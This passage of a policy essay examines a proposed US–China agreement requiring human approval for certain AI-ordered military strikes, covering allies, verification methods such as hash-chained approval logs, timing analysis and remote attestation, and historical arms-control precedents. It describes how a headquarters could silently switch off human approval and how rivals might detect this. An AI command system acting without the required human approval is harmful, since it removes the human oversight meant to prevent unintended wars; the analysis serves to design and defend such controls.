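The United States and China could start by themselves. They have the most advanced military AI, and a war between them worries people most. Russia would be next, but it has shown little interest. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." Waiting for Russia would give it a veto, so the United States and China could sign first and apply the rules only to each other, although their officers would then have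 to train to fight both with and without the rules.

Allies would be harder to leave out of an agreement. Suppose a country helping the relief force in the blockade has its own AI, which orders a strike on the mainland. The blockading state would probably blame the relief force's government, whose satellites may have supplied the coordinates. Each party should therefore be responsible for every force under its command, including foreign forces, and should share targeting data only with allies that keep the same list. Some allies would resent having to follow rules they did not negotiate, but they might still prefer that to the risk of being bombed because of another ally's AI.

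The island under blockade is the most awkward case. If the blockading state claims the island as its own, as China claims Taiwan, it will not sign anything with the island's government. That government could make the same promises in a separate statement, but an island fighting for survival has less reason than anyone to wait an hour before it fires at the coast. The relief force would have to persuade it.

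Other countries would mostly be bystanders, though some host foreign bases. Under the draft, a first strike on such a base would count as a strike on a new area, so a human would have to order it. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang also wants official and unofficial talks to include views from the Global South. Those states could do little to enforce an agreement between two great powers. But many of them will buy military AI from one or the other, and a seller could make the same five clauses a condition of the sale.

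## Could compliance be checked, and would the agreement survive a war?

A theatre headquarters could stop complying with the agreement by changing one software setting. Suppose its AI drafts an order to strike a new kind of target, and the software holds the order until a named general has considered it for an hour and approved it. If an officer then changes the setting, the same software sends the next such order without human approval. The change takes a minute and leaves the building, computers and staff as they were, and the officer could reverse it before an inspector got through the gate.

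Some weapons already raise this problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, warn that a state could update its software after inspectors left, which is far quicker than building more missiles. A headquarters wouldn't need an update, because the five draft clauses let an AI issue most orders by itself. Its software would already have both modes, and an inspector would have to find out which decisions each mode applied to.

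### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating only partly explains why arms control is rare. A state can usually prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect, but inspection can also reveal information that would help the other side win a war. If catching a cheat takes more transparency than a state can safely allow, there will be no deal, even if both sides would gain from one.

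One of their main examples is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because inspectors would have discovered how few supplies it had. Limits on battleships lasted more than a decade because spies and newspapers could see battleships being built, so no country had to admit inspectors.

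By this reasoning, a theatre headquarters is about the worst place to inspect. To confirm that a human makes the reserved decisions, an inspector would need to see the software's settings, the approvals and probably the evidence the general saw. The same rooms hold the war plan, the target lists and clues to where the intelligence came from.

Narrower inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles, gave inspectors much less access. American officials had devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile as it left a missile factory, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. No comparable sensor exists for checking whether a general has read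 a plan.

Speed is a further obstacle. Coe and Vaynman give a condition for a deal that relies only on each side's own intelligence. In slightly simpler symbols, it is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *c*.

Here λ is the chance that a cheat finishes arming within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the attempt in that period. *G* is what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught and punished, *c* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the benefit the deal creates, which is the most the other side can offer for compliance. As before, δ is the weight a state puts on the next period. Changing a setting costs almost nothing, so *c* is about zero. Then δ cancels out, leaving

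τ ≥ λ(*G*/*S* − 1)/(1 − λ).

If *G* is twice *S*, the detection needed to deter cheating depends on λ. A battleship takes about three years to build, so its λ is roughly 1/36 a month, and a 3% chance of detection each month is enough. If λ is a half, detection has to be certain. Above a half, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating, because the cheat usually has the advantage before anyone can respond. A headquarters that cheats by changing a setting is in this last group, since it finishes within a minute.

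The model fits this case imperfectly, since Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is slow and that everyone learns immediately when cheating has succeeded. A rival might never find out that a headquarters had stopped asking for approval. But the formula still gives some grounds for hope, because the deal holds without monitoring if *G* is no larger than *S*. Changing a setting gives a state a lead only until its rival notices and does the same, whereas a secret battleship could give it a lead of years. An agreement on human command therefore depends less on inspectors than on ensuring that removing human approval is slow and gains a state little.

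### Six possible checks

| Check | Does it exist? | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Yes, though many of the relevant rules are secret | Very little |
| Observers at exercises | For troop exercises in Europe, but not for AI command | How a staff plans, and how fast |
| Counting headquarters staff | Only as intelligence estimates | Where command posts are and who runs them |
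| Sealed logs of approvals | The cryptography does; no agreement between rivals uses it this way | One decision at a time, after the event |
| Timing of orders | Intelligence services can already attempt it | Nothing beyond what the rival can already intercept |
| Monitoring of chips and software | Partly; many of the tools are only designs | Possibly how the command system works |

Doctrine is the easiest thing to check. Armed forces have to teach it to thousands of officers, and it is hard to teach one procedure while secretly planning to use another. A rival could also treat it as a warning if a new edition left out the sentence about human approval. But a secret annex could suspend the rule in wartime, and outsiders can't read the Chinese rule against AI command.

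Observers at command-post exercises would see more. Headquarters often hold these exercises, in which a staff fights an invented war on its computers and few troops move. A visiting officer could watch the named general receive a reserved decision, ask for another option and refuse. The visitor could also ask the staff to use the off switch. This would show that the procedure exists and that people know how to follow it, but not what they do when there are no visitors. The host could protect its secrets by using an invented map and invented forces, but the exercise would then be weaker evidence of how its staff behave in war.

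The number of staff limits how many decisions people can properly make. If each reserved decision takes an hour and two officers share the post in 12-hour shifts, they can make at most 24 a day. A headquarters that made 60 would have broken the rule at least 36 times. But a rival could only check this if it knew how many decisions were made, and officers at a fully staffed headquarters could still approve everything without reading it. A shrinking staff may not be a sign of cheating, because Jensen and others want smaller staffs for good reasons.

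Logs are more promising. The headquarters would record each reserved decision with the time, the officer's name and the evidence shown. A program would then turn the record and the previous record's code into a short code called a hash. Altering any record would change its hash and all the later ones. Every midnight the headquarters would send the latest hash to the rival government, which could learn nothing about the plans from it. After an incident, the headquarters would show the rival the record in question, and the rival could check it against the hash it already held. A common variant lets someone show one record without showing the rest. An American company called Surety used this method in the 1990s, when it began printing hashes in The New York Times so that its customers could prove when their documents had existed.

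If the relief force in the blockade case had hit the mobile launcher, the force's log might show that the commander had approved strikes on mainland launchers the previous afternoon. The blockading state would then know that the software had not gone out of control, though it might not welcome evidence that the strike was deliberate.

A log can prove that nobody altered a record later, but not that the record was true when someone wrote it. An aide could use the general's pass, or the general could sign without reading. A state could also run a second system that keeps no log. However, a strike that plainly happened but has no record would be strong evidence of a violation.

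Intelligence services can also study timing. If a headquarters hits a kind of target it has never hit before, nine minutes after the target appears, nobody spent an hour deciding. One such case might have an innocent explanation, such as an earlier approval that the rival doesn't know about, but twenty would be hard to explain. A state could avoid suspicion by programming its AI to wait an hour, but it would then lose most of the speed it gained by cheating. Checking timing therefore reduces the reward for cheating even if it never catches anyone. The main drawback of this method is false accusations. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms increase, because complying no longer protects a state from punishment.

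Recent technical work on verification mostly concerns large-scale AI rather than military command systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment, and considers how to combine methods to cover each other's weak points. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, report that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace them. The data centres needed to train the largest models are hard to hide, but a command system might run on a few racks of computers in a bunker, and an armed force would refuse inspectors access to it.

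Cloud companies already use remote attestation to reassure customers. A computer uses a key built into its hardware to sign a statement of which program it is running. This could show that a machine was running the version of the software that waits for approval, but not whether another machine was sending the orders. Scharre and Lamberth mention continuous monitoring of software as a future possibility and consider inspections a weak solution until someone can reliably detect quick changes to the software.

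### Agreements that held in peacetime

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that Cold War rivals designed confidence-building measures to serve their shared interest in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. Several of these measures worked for decades without inspectors.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The USS Walker collided with two Soviet ships in two days in May 1967. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and told crews how to signal and keep clear. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. It didn't stop every incident, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American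 warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed. But captains could see violations for themselves, and either navy could retaliate by harassing the other's ships.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest a similar approach for AI, in which states could regulate how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels, whatever software steers them. Such a rule would be fairly easy to check, but it would cover only a ship's actions, not who ordered them.

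The Moscow–Washington hotline, a teleprinter link that opened in 1963, was even easier to keep. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the USS Liberty, which had just been attacked, were only going to investigate. Neither side had to give up a weapon or trust the other, and a government that neglected its end of the line would mostly have hurt itself. Jiang's hotline for AI incidents could last for the same reasons if both governments answered it.

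The Vienna Document of 1990 had less success. Its later versions require states in Europe and North America to announce exercises of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead, and to invite observers if there are 13,000 or more. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, but several NATO governments believed there were many more. Russia also held large snap exercises, which are exempt from advance notice if the troops themselves get no warning. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain its forces near the border. Russia didn't answer, and invaded within two weeks. The procedure couldn't restrain a government that had chosen war, although Russia's silence was a further warning. The document's record also suggests that states will exploit any threshold, so a rule that applied only to operations above a certain size would lead to many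 operations just below it.

### Limits under fire

Before the Second World War, the main naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink a merchant ship before getting its crew and passengers to safety. Hitler ordered his navy to follow maritime law on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. That evening a German submarine sank the liner Athenia, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship, and killed more than 100 people. Within weeks Germany was loosening the rules. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

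Scharre and Lamberth argue that the rule failed because submarines could hardly follow it. A submarine had to surface to give warning, which made it an easy target, and it had no room for a ship's crew. Britain made compliance more dangerous by arming merchant ships, which could also radio a submarine's position to the navy. The threat of punishment did little. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but did not base his sentence on those breaches, because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way.

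The draft clause on lost contact has the same weakness, since jamming can make it very costly to obey.

Poison gas is the best example of a limit that held in war. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but none made significant use of gas on Europe's battlefields. Moral scruples did not restrain Germany, which murdered people with gas in the Holocaust, or Japan, which used it against China, a country with no gas of its own. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the major powers feared retaliation in kind and expected little advantage from gas. "No gas" was also a clear line, and governments could keep their stocks under central control. In December 1943, German bombers attacking the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas for use in retaliation. The accidental release killed many people but did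 not start a chemical war.

British and German restraint in bombing cities broke down after an accident. Hitler had reserved for himself the decision to order terror attacks on Britain, but on 24 August 1940 several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and within weeks both sides had largely stopped holding back. Bombers were already hitting military targets near cities, so Britain could not easily tell an error from a change of policy.

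Some geographic limits have held up better. During the Korean War, President Truman refused to let American aircraft bomb Chinese bases in Manchuria, and the Communist side did not attack American bases in Japan. Pilots sometimes crossed the border in pursuit, but the limit broadly held for almost three years. It resembles the draft rule on new areas, since Truman kept the decision to widen the war for himself.

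These cases support Scharre and Lamberth's general account that limits tend to last when the line is clear, armed forces are able to comply, few states have to agree and each fears the other's response. Whether the limit is in a binding treaty seems to matter very little. An agreement between the United States and China would need only two states to agree, but it is weaker on clarity, because a rule that allows AI to give some orders but not others is closer to "some gas" than to "no gas".

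### What could hold without inspectors

Victims of a gas attack could tell that gas had been used, but victims of a missile strike can't tell whether a human approved it, and they may not care. They would therefore retaliate for the strike itself, not for the missing approval. The threat of retaliation could still help indirectly, because a government that fears retaliation for a strike on the mainland has good reason to make sure that no machine orders one by mistake.

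That interest in control would probably do most to keep the agreement going. According to AI Frontiers, no government is likely to hand nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. Control is also valuable for conventional strikes that might lead to nuclear war. It matters much less for routine strikes, and a ruler who distrusts his generals may even prefer a machine to them.

Training could make human command slow to abandon. A government could teach every ship's captain and missile crew to ignore an order to strike the mainland unless it came with a code from a named human post. To drop that requirement, it would have to tell thousands of people, some of whom might object or talk. Removing approval would then take weeks instead of a minute, which would make λ much smaller. Uncrewed launchers have nobody aboard to object, so their designers would have to build the check into the hardware,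 much as engineers fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons. Some officers would resist this because it would bind their own side even if the enemy cheated.

Domestic law would work better in some countries than in others. If Congress barred AI from ordering certain strikes, an officer who switched off human approval could face prosecution, and engineers at the software company would have reason to report it. China has no independent court that could hold the Communist Party to such a rule, though the party can punish officers who break its orders. American compliance would therefore be easier to see than Chinese compliance. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States complained of the same imbalance with the Soviet Union, and they expect open societies to reach deals more easily with each other than with closed ones.

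Even full compliance would not prevent every unintended attack. In a 2019 article comparing military AI with nuclear weapons, Matthijs Maas argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents". The sociologist Charles Perrow used this term for failures that arise when parts of a complex system interact too quickly for anyone to intervene. Maas concludes that assurances of meaningful human control are therefore largely inadequate. Such accidents are a serious problem for an agreement that relies on fear of retaliation, because they can look like violations, as the accidental bombing of London did in 1940.

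Maas is more hopeful about the slower effects of arms control. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons, he argues that established norms can slow the spread of a technology and that organised groups of experts can help bring about agreements. The participants in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua could become such a group, but they would have to exert their influence before a war.

### The first week

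Sceptics expect little from any agreement of this kind. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. It also complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process. Recent history gives them some support. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) notes that most arms control mechanisms came under growing stress over the previous decade and that several treaties collapsed.

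A sceptic could describe the first week of a major war like this. On the first day, jamming cuts half the links between headquarters and forces. On the second, a missile kills the general who holds the reserved decisions, and nobody is sure whether her deputy is alive. On the third, an attack comes so fast that her staff conclude a machine must have ordered it. On the fourth, they suspend the one-hour rule until the situation is clearer, and the enemy notices. Neither government goes back to the rule, because each now cares more about surviving the month than about how its rival behaves next year.

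This is quite plausible, but a rule kept in crises may provide most of its benefit before a war starts. In the blockade case, the radar goes silent before anyone has struck the mainland, so the commander's decision could still prevent the larger war. Suppose two rivals go through five serious crises, each with a 10% chance of becoming a major war. The chance of at least one war is 41%. If keeping humans in command cut the risk in each crisis to 7%, that chance would fall to 30%, even if the rule lapsed on the first day of every war. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much human command would reduce the risk. But the hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement were useful even though the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other.

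The reply is weaker if both sides expect the rule to lapse as soon as fighting starts, because each may then switch modes when war seems likely. Commanders would have one reason to hesitate, since they would be fighting the war in a mode their staffs had hardly practised. A state could practise it in secret, but the more it practised, the more evidence the rival's intelligence services could find.

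Negotiators could also limit how much of the agreement lapses when one side breaks it. When several powers joined the 1925 ban on gas, they declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. This made the threat of retaliation explicit, and the ban still held in Europe. An agreement on human command could let a state respond to a violation by suspending only the clause that its rival broke, and only for a few days.

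Some clauses would probably last much longer than others. The one-hour minimum and the rule on lost contact would be under pressure from the first night, because both cause delays in battle and the enemy can make those delays worse. The rule on new areas might last for months, as the limit on bombing Manchuria did. The rule on nuclear command and early-warning systems has the best chance of lasting, because few decisions about attacking them would come up in a day and both governments would have reason to fear the consequences of a mistake. A general who had given up the one-hour minimum could still insist on deciding personally whether to attack an early-warning radar.
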